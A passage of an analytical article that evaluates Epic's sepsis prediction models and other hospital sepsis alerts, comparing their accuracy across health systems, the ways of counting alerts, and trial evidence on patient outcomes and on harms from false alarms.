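Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022. Epic trained the new model on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of the billing codes it used for the first version. Its spokesperson said Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed the first version. That fits the first version's training data, which ended in 2015, but Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before Epic released that version.

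According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, which had raised ESM v1's scores after a doctor already suspected infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that ESM v2 uses 66 of the 900 items of patient data Epic considered. Those 66 items still include drugs given, procedures and nurses' assessments, so clinicians' actions can still change the score.

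ESM v1 has fixed weights, so a pulse of 110 adds the same amount to every patient's score, but ESM v2 uses decision trees, which can make the effect of one finding depend on another. A fast pulse might add little on the hip patient's first evening, when her blood pressure and white cell count are normal, and much more two days later, when her blood pressure is falling. The score is also no longer a percentage, so a patient who scores 60 is at higher risk than one who scores 50 but does not have a 60% chance of sepsis.

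The biggest practical change is that Epic now recommends training the model on each hospital's own records before clinicians use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this process at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals. Epic supplied the model's structure and list of inputs. The health system matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from the first five months of 2023.

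Tuning the model to a hospital should help if its patients or record-keeping are unusual. But because the Sepsis-3 labels depend on cultures and antibiotics, tuning may also train the model partly to predict which patients that hospital's doctors tend to treat.

Many hospitals have been slow to switch to ESM v2. In May 2025, Epic reported 78 health care organisations on ESM v2 and 125 on ESM v1. By August, 95 organisations were using ESM v2, and more than 100 still had ESM v1, nearly three years after ESM v2 came out.

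### The four-system test

Wong and colleagues tested ESM v2 at four health systems, starting when each one switched to it. The study periods ranged from two months at Emory to more than 17 months at Oregon Health & Science University and covered 227,091 encounters, many of them emergency visits that ended within hours. All four systems had tuned the model. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

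| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per true one, within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly matched the company's. ESM v2 also beat ESM v1 on the same patients at every site and every threshold. With both models set to catch 60% of cases, ESM v1 flagged 6 to 13 patients without sepsis for each patient with it, and ESM v2 flagged 3 to 7. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, Epic said that hospitals on the new version had seen fewer false positives. The company gave no figures, but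 these results make its claim plausible.

At Michigan, ESM v2 reduced missed cases more than false alarms. ESM v1 caught 33% of cases with a specificity of 83% in the 2021 study there, while ESM v2 caught 60% with the same specificity in the newer study. PPV rose only from 12% to 13% because 4.1% of patients in the newer study had sepsis, compared with 7% in the older one. If 7% had had sepsis in the newer study, ESM v2's PPV would have been about 21%. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one included people who only visited the emergency department.

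### How specific would the model have to be?

Of 1,000 patients like Michigan's, 41 have sepsis and 959 do not. A model that catches 60% of cases flags about 25 of the 41. If a hospital wants half of its alerts to be true, the model can wrongly flag only about 25 of the 959, which requires a specificity of about 97.4%. The actual specificity of 83% produces about 163 false alerts, so the model would have to cut its false alerts by about 85% without missing any more cases.

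At MetroHealth, where sepsis was rarer, the specificity would have to reach about 98.9%. It was 96%, the highest of the four sites. Even so, the model's PPV was lower there than at Oregon, where the specificity was 88% but sepsis was more than three times as common.

Per 1,000 patients, the model flagged about 50 people at MetroHealth and 188 at Michigan. Staff at MetroHealth would have far fewer patients to check, although most of those checks would still find no sepsis. MetroHealth's PPV was only slightly higher than Michigan's, so PPV alone would understate the difference in workload.

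Raising the threshold also failed to bring PPV above 50% at Mass General Brigham, even at scores that few patients reached. A threshold of 9 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. It caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all patients, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis.

### Patients who had no usable score

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour until a complete blood count comes back, because the early scores are too variable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

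The 60% sensitivity applies only to the cases left after the exclusions. Counting the excluded patients as missed lowers it to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. No model could have given much warning for people who arrived with sepsis, but a hospital that expects the software to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be disappointed. How much this matters depends partly on how quickly the laboratory can return a blood count.

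### Ahead of the doctors?

At Michigan, ESM v1 did no better than chance when researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians' first sepsis-related orders. Wong and colleagues ran a similar check on ESM v2, moving the cutoff for scores in each sepsis case back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Unlike ESM v1, ESM v2 provides information that does not depend on clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

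Among the patients the model flagged, the median warning before the first of those orders varied from 7.1 hours at Michigan to 3.4 at Oregon, 3.2 at MetroHealth and 1.4 at Emory. At Oregon, at least a quarter of these patients had essentially no warning time. An hour or two could still be useful if a nurse goes to the bedside at once, but half of the warnings at Emory would leave less than an hour and a half to notice and respond.

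Mass General Brigham's results are more mixed. Accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* concludes that performance before clinical recognition did not decline significantly, but that is hard to accept for lactate, which was usually the earliest sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in the Michigan data. In the same lactate analysis, a summary measure of PPV across thresholds rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction may have left a group with more sepsis, whose patients are harder to rank.

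These comparisons also leave out the patients who might gain most, those whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, so researchers can't tell whether the model would have found them.

Clinicians at the four health systems could see the alerts, as they could in the Houston study of ESM v1. The alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because all four systems had already been using ESM v1 alerts and sepsis rates did not change after the switch. The tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine, another Massachusetts health system, support that view. They ran in silent mode, so clinicians did not see the alerts, and they found similar AUROCs when they counted by patient.

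### Emergency departments, wards and older patients

ESM v2 does best in emergency departments. Currey and Tarabichi (2025), who also worked on the four-system study, tested it on 35,076 visits to the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. ESM v2 had an AUROC of 0.90 there, compared with 0.77 for ESM v1.

Mass General Brigham's team compared locations within one health system, checking whether sepsis began in the eight hours after each score. The AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. This pattern may explain part of the gap between the four health systems, since the AUROC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department.

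A high AUROC in an emergency department partly reflects how many patients, such as those with sprained ankles, are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, so a ward doctor who relied on the overall figure would expect a much better tool. At the best-balanced threshold for the admitted group, the model flagged 36% of patients, and about one in five of those flagged had sepsis.

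Age has a similar effect. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis set off an alert. Patients over 69 made up about a quarter of the hospitalisations but about 60% of the false alarms (calculated from the study's figures). The hip patient, at 70, belongs to this group, in which an alert is hardest to interpret.

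The model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. Mass General Brigham tested the same scores against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which was used to train the model, 0.94 under criteria based on Medicare's quality measure, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. PPV was 11% under Sepsis-3 but 6–7% under the other two, mainly because fewer patients met them. A hospital that judges itself by the Medicare measure would therefore see a higher AUROC but a larger share of false alarms than one that uses Sepsis-3.

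### Counting patients or counting scores

ESM v2 gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so researchers have to decide what counts as one prediction. Most count by patient. They take one score, usually the highest, from each hospital stay and ask whether that patient developed sepsis. The alternative is to count by prediction, checking whether sepsis followed each score within a set number of hours.

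Suppose pain puts the hip patient above the threshold at five hourly checks on her first evening, and she scores above it again at the three checks before her sepsis begins on the third day. A man with severe heart failure stays just as long, never has an infection and scores above the threshold at 20 checks. Counting by patient gives one true alert and one false one, a PPV of 50%. Counting by prediction, where an alert is true only if sepsis begins within eight hours, gives 3 true alerts out of 28, or 11%.

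Tuttle and colleagues did both on the same data, from 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals between August and October 2024. They used the standard, untuned version of ESM v2 and a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations.

At the patient level, the AUROC was 0.86, the sensitivity 62% and the PPV 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for every true one. The median warning time for the cases the model flagged was two hours. At the prediction level, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

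Counting by patient tends to make a model look more accurate than it is, partly because it treats 20 false alarms about one man as a single error. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues also took the highest score from the eight hours before onset. Choosing that window requires already knowing when the sepsis began. The window also excludes any earlier false alarms about the same patient, such as the hip patient's five on her first evening.

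Short visits also make the model look more accurate. The median patient without sepsis at Tufts stayed 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores, whereas an eight-hour window holds up to 32. Patients without sepsis therefore often had fewer chances to reach a high score than patients with it. This bias can reverse when everyone stays for days, as may have happened in Kamran and colleagues' test of ESM v1 on hospital inpatients.

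The four-system study counted a sepsis case as caught if any score before onset passed the threshold, however early. In Oregon, a quarter of the flagged sepsis cases had their first high score more than 81 hours before onset. An alert three days ahead may mean that the patient was frail or very ill, but it would be unlikely to lead a doctor to start antibiotics. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases at some point, but only 22% of the scores from the 12 hours before onset were above the threshold.

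Which way of counting is better depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital responds once per patient, so counting by patient comes close to the work involved. If a pop-up appears whenever the score is high, counting by prediction is closer to what nurses and doctors experience. But its results depend on the time window, which researchers can choose freely. In the four-system study, there were 24 to 69 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. The range was 21 to 35 with a 12-hour window and 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

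Wong and colleagues describe the 12-hour figures as the number of alerts a hospital must manage or silence to catch one case. The raw count per patient would be higher. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for the three hours before sepsis contributes 12 true scores for the same case.

### Why the Tufts figure is so low

Counting by prediction also lowered the AUROC in the other two studies, but much less. The model's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems with a 12-hour window and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour window, compared with 0.62 at Tufts.

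Tufts hadn't tuned the model, which may be part of the explanation, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would improve it. But the untuned model's AUROC of 0.86 by patient is well within the tuned results of 0.82 to 0.92, so a lack of tuning would have to lower the score far more under one way of counting than the other. None of these studies measured the benefit of tuning by comparing tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

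The choice of scores also differed. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This left out alerts about patients whose sepsis started almost at once. The eight-hour window alone can't explain the result, because Mass General Brigham also looked eight hours ahead.

Weighting probably matters more. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, giving more weight to hours with more patients. Each AUROC therefore compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. Wong and colleagues appear to have pooled scores from all hours, so a patient in the second hour of their stay could be compared with one on the fifth day.

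Pooling gives the model credit for scoring patients higher soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely to begin. At Tufts, 72% of cases started within 12 hours, and 13.6% of scores reached the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. The hourly method gives no credit for this, and it draws heavily on long stays, since a patient who stays 30 hours is checked many more times than one who goes home after five. The low hourly figure therefore suggests that, among patients who have been on a ward equally long, ESM v2 is poor at identifying who is about to develop sepsis.

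The false alarm figures vary much less than the AUROCs. Tufts' PPV of about 4% means roughly 25 high scores for each true positive, well within the range of 21 to 35 at the four health systems. Hospitals with quite different AUROCs could expect a similar ratio of useless alerts to useful ones if every high score triggered an alert.

### Silencing repeated alerts

Few hospitals would want every high score to reach a clinician. A common solution is silencing, which suppresses further alerts about a patient for a fixed time after one has fired. Wong et al. and Tuttle et al. each simulated silencing alerts for eight hours.

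At the four health systems, silencing substantially reduced the number of alerts, most of which came soon after admission. PPV remained low, as one would expect, because silencing removes repeat alerts without improving how the model selects patients to flag.

At Tufts, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppressed alerts that would have come closer to its onset. Suppose the hip patient's score passes the threshold at 8 in the morning because of pain. A nurse examines her and finds no sign of infection, and the software sends no more alerts until 4 in the afternoon. If her score climbs again at noon and sepsis begins at 3, nobody gets the alert that would have warned of it.

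The two results are compatible because one study measured how many alerts remained and the other measured how well they singled out patients about to develop sepsis. The fall to 0.53 may overstate the harm from silencing alerts. If the first alert comes six hours before sepsis and the nurse acts on it, silencing the next 23 scores does no harm, but the silent hours can still count as misses in an hourly test. Counting the patients whose only timely alert was suppressed would measure the harm more directly.

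Eight hours is also a long time to silence alerts for a condition in which the median warning time at Tufts was two hours. A hospital could shorten the silence, or allow a new alert during it after a further steep rise in the score, but either change would bring back some repeat alerts. Neither study tested these alternatives.

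## Do sepsis warnings help patients?

Sepsis warnings have helped patients in some hospitals and made no visible difference in others, and the accuracy of the alerts doesn't explain why. In a randomised trial at Stanford's teaching hospital, 61% of alerts were correct, a higher PPV than in any of the outside tests of Epic's models described above, yet clinicians treated patients no differently. A trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland used ESM v1, whose predictions at Michigan were no better than chance before doctors acted. Patients in the MetroHealth trial got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when clinicians could see their alerts.

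An alert helps only if the patient has sepsis, nobody has started treating it, someone acts on the warning, and acting earlier improves the outcome. Most accuracy tests check only the first condition. At Stanford, two-thirds of flagged patients were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics. If that share was the same for true and false alerts, only about 21 of every 100 alerts were for patients who had sepsis and were not yet on these drugs.

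Few studies track sepsis alerts all the way to patient outcomes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts in emergency care, and only three measured what happened once a hospital used the alert. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 22 studies with 19,580 patients, but only one was a randomised trial. Randomisation is especially important here because sepsis mortality has tended to fall over the years anyway, partly because hospitals diagnose more mild cases. Comparing outcomes with those from the year before will therefore make almost any new alert look effective.

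### Trials that randomised patients

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the MetroHealth trial, which ran in the main emergency department from August to December 2019. The last digit of each patient's internal number determined their group. When a patient in the alert group reached a score of 5, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and a pharmacist was notified. For the other group, the software recorded the alert without notifying staff.

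The trial included 598 patients. Those in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. Over 28 days, the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the rest.

Tarabichi's 2021 presentation of the results, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, reports that 4.6% of patients in the alert group died in hospital, compared with 8.0% in the other group. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.086). Patients in the alert group also had shorter stays and fewer return visits, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own. The trial supports a modest overall benefit but does not show that the alert saved lives.

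The pharmacists probably deserve some of the credit. The median time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6, and the time from order to first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A warning to the doctor could explain the faster orders, but the wait for the first dose begins after the doctor has decided to treat, when a pharmacist can still shorten it.

Staff knew which patients had a visible flag, and the same people treated both groups. If those patients moved to the front of the pharmacist's queue, the others may have waited longer than they would have with no alerts, which would exaggerate the benefit. Faster antibiotics can't easily account for the extra 1.6 days alive and out of hospital. The correlation between time to antibiotics and that outcome was only −0.18, so timing explained about 3% of the variation between patients.

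Even so, the result is a useful corrective to the accuracy studies. Tarabichi told Case Western Reserve University that recent studies had tested the score in isolation, which is not how a hospital would use it.

The Stanford trial tested an alert on medical and surgical wards. The alert fired when a patient had signs of infection, signs of organ dysfunction and at least three SIRS criteria. The system sent a text page to doctors on the medical teams and to a crisis nurse, an intensive care nurse who circulates through the hospital helping with patients who are getting worse. It then sent no more alerts about the same patient for 48 hours. The hospital had trained the recipients, who were supposed to go to the bedside, decide whether the patient had severe sepsis and agree on what to do.

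Live alerts had no measurable effect on antibiotic orders or mortality. Clinicians ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35.0% of the 595 patients with live alerts and 36.7% of the 528 with silent ones. In-hospital mortality at 30 days was 6.2% with live alerts and 6.8% with silent ones.

The trial enrolled far fewer than the planned 3,000 patients because the hospital's quality committee stopped it early to use the alert for every patient. A trial this small can miss a modest benefit. The researchers had hoped antibiotic orders would rise by four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the trial's counts, runs from a decrease of about seven points to an increase of about four, so a rise as large as they hoped for is unlikely but not quite ruled out.

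Afterwards, the researchers asked clinicians about alerts that had been correct. More than half of those who answered said the alert had not picked up a real change in the patient's condition. Many had already diagnosed sepsis and begun treatment. Some also disagreed with the treatment the hospital recommended. In 26 cases of confirmed sepsis, only two doctors gave the full recommended volume of fluid, mostly because the others worried about giving too much, and a better prediction would not have changed their minds.

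*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a much smaller randomised trial with a more encouraging result. Among its 142 patients, a machine learning alert reduced deaths and shortened stays. With so few patients, a few more or fewer deaths could have changed the result.

### Trials that randomised wards or departments

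The largest trial, SCREEN (Arabi et al., *JAMA*, 2025), covered 60,055 patients on the wards of five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alert used quick SOFA (qSOFA), a simple rule that needs no blood tests. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. The alert began in silent mode on all 45 wards. The researchers then switched it on in five wards at a time, usually every two months. The live alert went to the patient's nurse and physician. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals had trained these clinicians and expected them to acknowledge the alert and document their response.

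Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%, according to a detailed appraisal of the trial in Critical Care Reviews. In the 12 hours after an alert, clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 14% of patients on live wards and 7% on silent ones. They measured lactate in 14% of patients on live wards and 10% on silent ones.

The mortality result is harder to interpret. Among screened patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of unscreened patients. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with screening (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

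Both figures can be right, because the screened patients came mostly from later in the trial, during the pandemic. Suppose that without alerts, 2.5% of patients would die in the first half of a trial and 4% in the second, and that alerts prevent 15% of deaths. If three-quarters of the unscreened patients come from the first half and three-quarters of the screened patients from the second, 2.9% of the unscreened and 3.1% of the screened will die. The screened patients have a higher crude death rate even though the alerts prevent deaths. Comparing wards within the same period shows the benefit.

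That comparison depends on accurately modeling how mortality changed over time, which Covid-19 made unusually hard. Nearly 12% of screened patients had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. Screened patients were also more likely to have weakened immune systems.

The size of the benefit is also surprising. A 15% reduction means about 165 fewer deaths among the screened patients. About 330 more flagged patients on live wards had fluids ordered within 12 hours than would have at the silent wards' rate, and about 370 more started a new antibiotic during their stay. Those extra treatments would have to be remarkably effective to prevent 165 deaths, although some patients may have benefited from earlier treatment or closer attention. SCREEN is reasonable evidence that a ward alert can reduce deaths, but much weaker evidence that it reduces them by 15%.

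*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), also a stepped-wedge trial, found no benefit from machine learning alerts for children in four emergency departments. The models ran on arrival and again two hours later to identify children who were not yet in shock but were likely to develop it. Of 200,354 visits, 1,331 involved suspected sepsis and met the trial's criteria. With the alert, 39.0% of these children received an antibiotic and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour, compared with 38.9% without it. Progression to shock didn't differ detectably either, though the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a substantial benefit or harm.

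Alert fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the alert rarely fired and clinicians found it unobtrusive. University of Colorado School of Medicine's *3 Qs for QI* (2025) instead cites the hospitals' existing care, which included a sepsis improvement programme that had run for ten years. That may be right, but there seems to have been some room to improve, since 61% of the children did not get both treatments within an hour. The clinicians still asked to keep the alert as a safety net against a rare catastrophic miss, though a trial of this size could not show whether it prevents such misses.

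Sepsis alerts sped up treatment slightly in a trial at a Thai hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 68.4% of 256 sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% of 318 others. The median time to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46. The model's AUROC of 0.93 was higher than ESM v2's at any of its four test sites, but patients were already being treated so quickly that the alerts could save little time.

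Getting clinicians to follow a treatment protocol more closely may not reduce deaths either. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (2023) tested reminder pages for doctors who had already agreed that sepsis was likely but had not finished the recommended three-hour set of tests and treatments. The hospital sent the reminders only in alternate weeks. Doctors ordered everything on time for 29.6% of patients with reminders and 21.1% without. Mortality was 8.4% with reminders and 8.3% without, but the trial was too small to show whether following the protocol affects mortality.

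### Before and after the alert

The most carefully analysed before-and-after study of a sepsis alert comes from UC San Diego. Its model, COMPOSER, is a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis in the next four hours. It labels a case "indeterminate" if the patient's data differ too much from its training data, which reduces false alarms. In December 2022, the health system turned on COMPOSER alerts for nurses in its two emergency departments.

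Each nurse got an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were under way, or that they would notify the doctor immediately. In more than half of their answers, they said they would notify the doctor, and they left only about 6% of alerts unanswered. This didn't change over the five months of the study. The hospital sent the alerts to nurses because they open charts more often than emergency doctors, who may have 15 to 20 patients at a time.

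Boussina and colleagues compared 1,152 sepsis patients from those five months with 5,065 from the previous 23 months. They estimate that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than it would have been without the alert (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), which amounts to 22 more survivors.

Most of that benefit comes from a forecast. Actual mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model that used the season, patient numbers, Covid-19 and how ill the patients were to predict that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. Allowing for winter is sensible, but if the forecast was one point too high, the benefit was 0.9 points rather than 1.9.

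The changes in treatment look too small to have saved 22 lives. The share of patients who got antibiotics within the study's time limit was 84.6%, compared with a forecast of 82.8%, a difference of at most about 21 patients. Some others probably got antibiotics earlier within the limit, and more patients in shock got enough fluid. Unless these other changes prevented many of the deaths, almost every additional patient treated on time would have had to survive because of the timely antibiotics.

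The hospitals also recorded more sepsis after the alert began, 7.9 cases a day compared with 7.2 before. If the alert led doctors to treat about 110 mildly ill people who would not otherwise have counted as cases, and all of them survived, that alone would lower mortality by about a percentage point. The patients' organ function and lactate levels were similar in both periods, which is some evidence against this explanation. More patients may instead have had sepsis that winter.

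Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but not at the other site, which takes the most complex cases. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation, and that a new alert may work partly by temporarily making staff more aware of sepsis.

The London evidence has the same weakness. Torjesen (2019), in the BMJ news report *Sepsis*, describes an alert that fires when measurements such as temperature, heart rate or glucose leave the normal range. Nurses see it as a pop-up or on a dashboard. According to the report, the alert helped reduce deaths and shorten stays. But hospitals usually launch an alert along with training, new protocols and considerable management attention, and a comparison over time can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the software.

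### Patients whose alerts clinicians answered

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, has some of the most widely quoted results. Scientific American reported that it helped clinicians treat sepsis nearly two hours earlier and cut hospital deaths from sepsis by 18%. Every patient in the study behind the second figure had an alert, so the study did not compare hospitals or patients with and without TREWS.

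TREWS is a machine learning system that Johns Hopkins researchers studied at five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where it replaced a pop-up based on SIRS criteria and signs of organ dysfunction. Over two years, a physician or advanced practice provider (such as a nurse practitioner) evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, whereas staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of their ESM alerts. This level of use is high, but it doesn't show that patients benefited.

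For the outcome study, Adams and colleagues (2022) started with 590,736 patients whom TREWS had monitored. Of these, 6,877 had sepsis and were flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Adams and colleagues compared the flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody had confirmed by then. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the adjusted difference in mortality as 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative difference of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with confirmation within three hours and 18% without it.

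Answering alerts promptly may well have saved lives. A doctor who confirms sepsis at 10 a.m. can start antibiotics at 10:15, hours earlier than one who doesn't look until 2 p.m. But the patients whose alerts were answered promptly could also have done better for reasons unrelated to the alert.

Patients whose alerts were answered promptly may have died less often because they were on better-staffed wards. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raises this problem. As an invented example, suppose alerts have no effect on survival. There are 1,000 sepsis patients on calm wards, where 14% die and staff answer 80% of alerts promptly, and 1,000 on overstretched wards, where 20% die and staff answer 30% promptly. Of the 1,100 patients with prompt answers, 172 die (15.6%), compared with 168 of the other 900 (18.7%). This difference of about three percentage points is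 almost as large as the one in the TREWS study.

Patients whose alerts were answered quickly may also have differed from those whose alerts were not. Sepsis is easier to confirm in a patient with a fever and a cough than in an old man who is only a little confused, whose doctor might open the alert, doubt it and wait. The old man would be diagnosed late and have a worse chance of survival even if the hospital had no software. The bias could also run the other way, since clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look sickest.

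The researchers left out patients who had antibiotics before the alert, so they didn't count early treatment that TREWS could not have prompted. They also adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, and Adams told Freethink that a broad team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. The researchers call the result an association. Adjustment can account only for what is in the record, which rarely shows that a nurse was covering two extra patients or that a doctor had doubts.

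The COMPOSER study unintentionally provides a check on this kind of comparison. It examined how soon sepsis patients got antibiotics after each type of response from the nurse. Compared with patients whose alert the nurse left unanswered, those whose nurse promised to notify the doctor got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner. Patients whose nurse answered "no infection suspected" also got them about 13 hours sooner, even though that answer gives nobody a reason to hurry. The second estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that just includes no difference, but it suggests that patients with answered and unanswered alerts differ in ways that the adjustment for age, sex, illness and patient numbers did not capture.

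In the TREWS study, the difference was larger, at 4.5 percentage points, for patients whom the system also marked as high risk (Medical Xpress, 2022). A real benefit should be largest in the sickest patients, but so should the harm from an overstretched ward. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells the technology. The results make it plausible that answering a TREWS alert quickly helps, but they don't show how many deaths a hospital would prevent by installing the system.

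### Harm from false alarms

A false sepsis alert can lead to antibiotics, fluids and blood tests for someone who doesn't need them. Suppose pain sets off the alert for the hip patient on her first evening, and the junior doctor starts antibiotics to be safe. She might develop a *C. difficile* infection a week later. A study that follows only patients with sepsis would not include her.

The COMPOSER study doesn't report what happened to patients whose alerts were false, a gap Boussina and colleagues acknowledge. In earlier tests at the same threshold, about 20% of the model's alerts were true. If that held in the emergency departments, roughly 190 of the 235 alerts each month were false.

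SCREEN counted every patient on the wards and found both benefits and harms. In the adjusted ratios below, a figure above 1 means the outcome was more common with screening.

| Outcome | Screening | No screening | Adjusted ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
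| Emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New dialysis or similar kidney support | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

If the results are taken at face value, screening led to about 40 more *C. difficile* infections and about 210 more patients starting kidney support, alongside the 165 fewer deaths. Some of the kidney support may have gone to people who would otherwise have died before needing it. Greater antibiotic use could explain the extra *C. difficile* infections, but it is hard to reconcile with the fall in resistant bacteria.

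There is little basis for blaming the pandemic for the harms while crediting the alert with the fall in deaths, because both results come from the same patients and much the same kind of adjustment. The pandemic left the screened group sicker. If the adjustment failed to remove that effect from the kidney figures, the mortality figure might be distorted too.

MetroHealth's trial found no increase in the use of antibiotics or fluids, or in *C. difficile* infections. This is reassuring about antibiotics, which about 70% of patients in each group received. It means little for *C. difficile*, because at the Saudi rate there would be only about three cases among the trial's 598 patients.

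Having a clinician confirm the alert doesn't prevent overtreatment. In the trial of reminder pages, a doctor had agreed that sepsis was likely in every patient, yet about a third of patients stopped antibiotics within 48 hours, which suggests that their doctors had changed their minds. More than two-thirds of patients had no pathogen grow from any culture, but this is weaker evidence because negative cultures are common in real sepsis. Pressure to treat quickly can make overtreatment worse. According to Tarabichi's presentation, researchers documented misdiagnosis and overuse of antibiotics when hospitals came under pressure to give them faster for pneumonia.

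Diverted attention is the hardest harm to measure. When a nurse spends ten minutes on a false alarm, another patient may get painkillers late, and that patient's chart won't show why. SCREEN's mortality result should include any deaths caused this way, because the trial counted all screened patients, including the roughly 85% who never had an alert. The MetroHealth and San Diego studies followed only flagged patients or those with sepsis, so they could not detect harm to anyone else.

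### When alerts have changed outcomes

At the hospitals where alerts seemed to help, some patients had not yet been treated when the alert fired. Before its trial, MetroHealth ran the alert silently for nine months and found that it fired before antibiotics in 54% of cases. At Stanford, it did so in only about a third. A hospital can measure this share in silent mode, before clinicians see any alerts, and it may be more informative than the AUROC.

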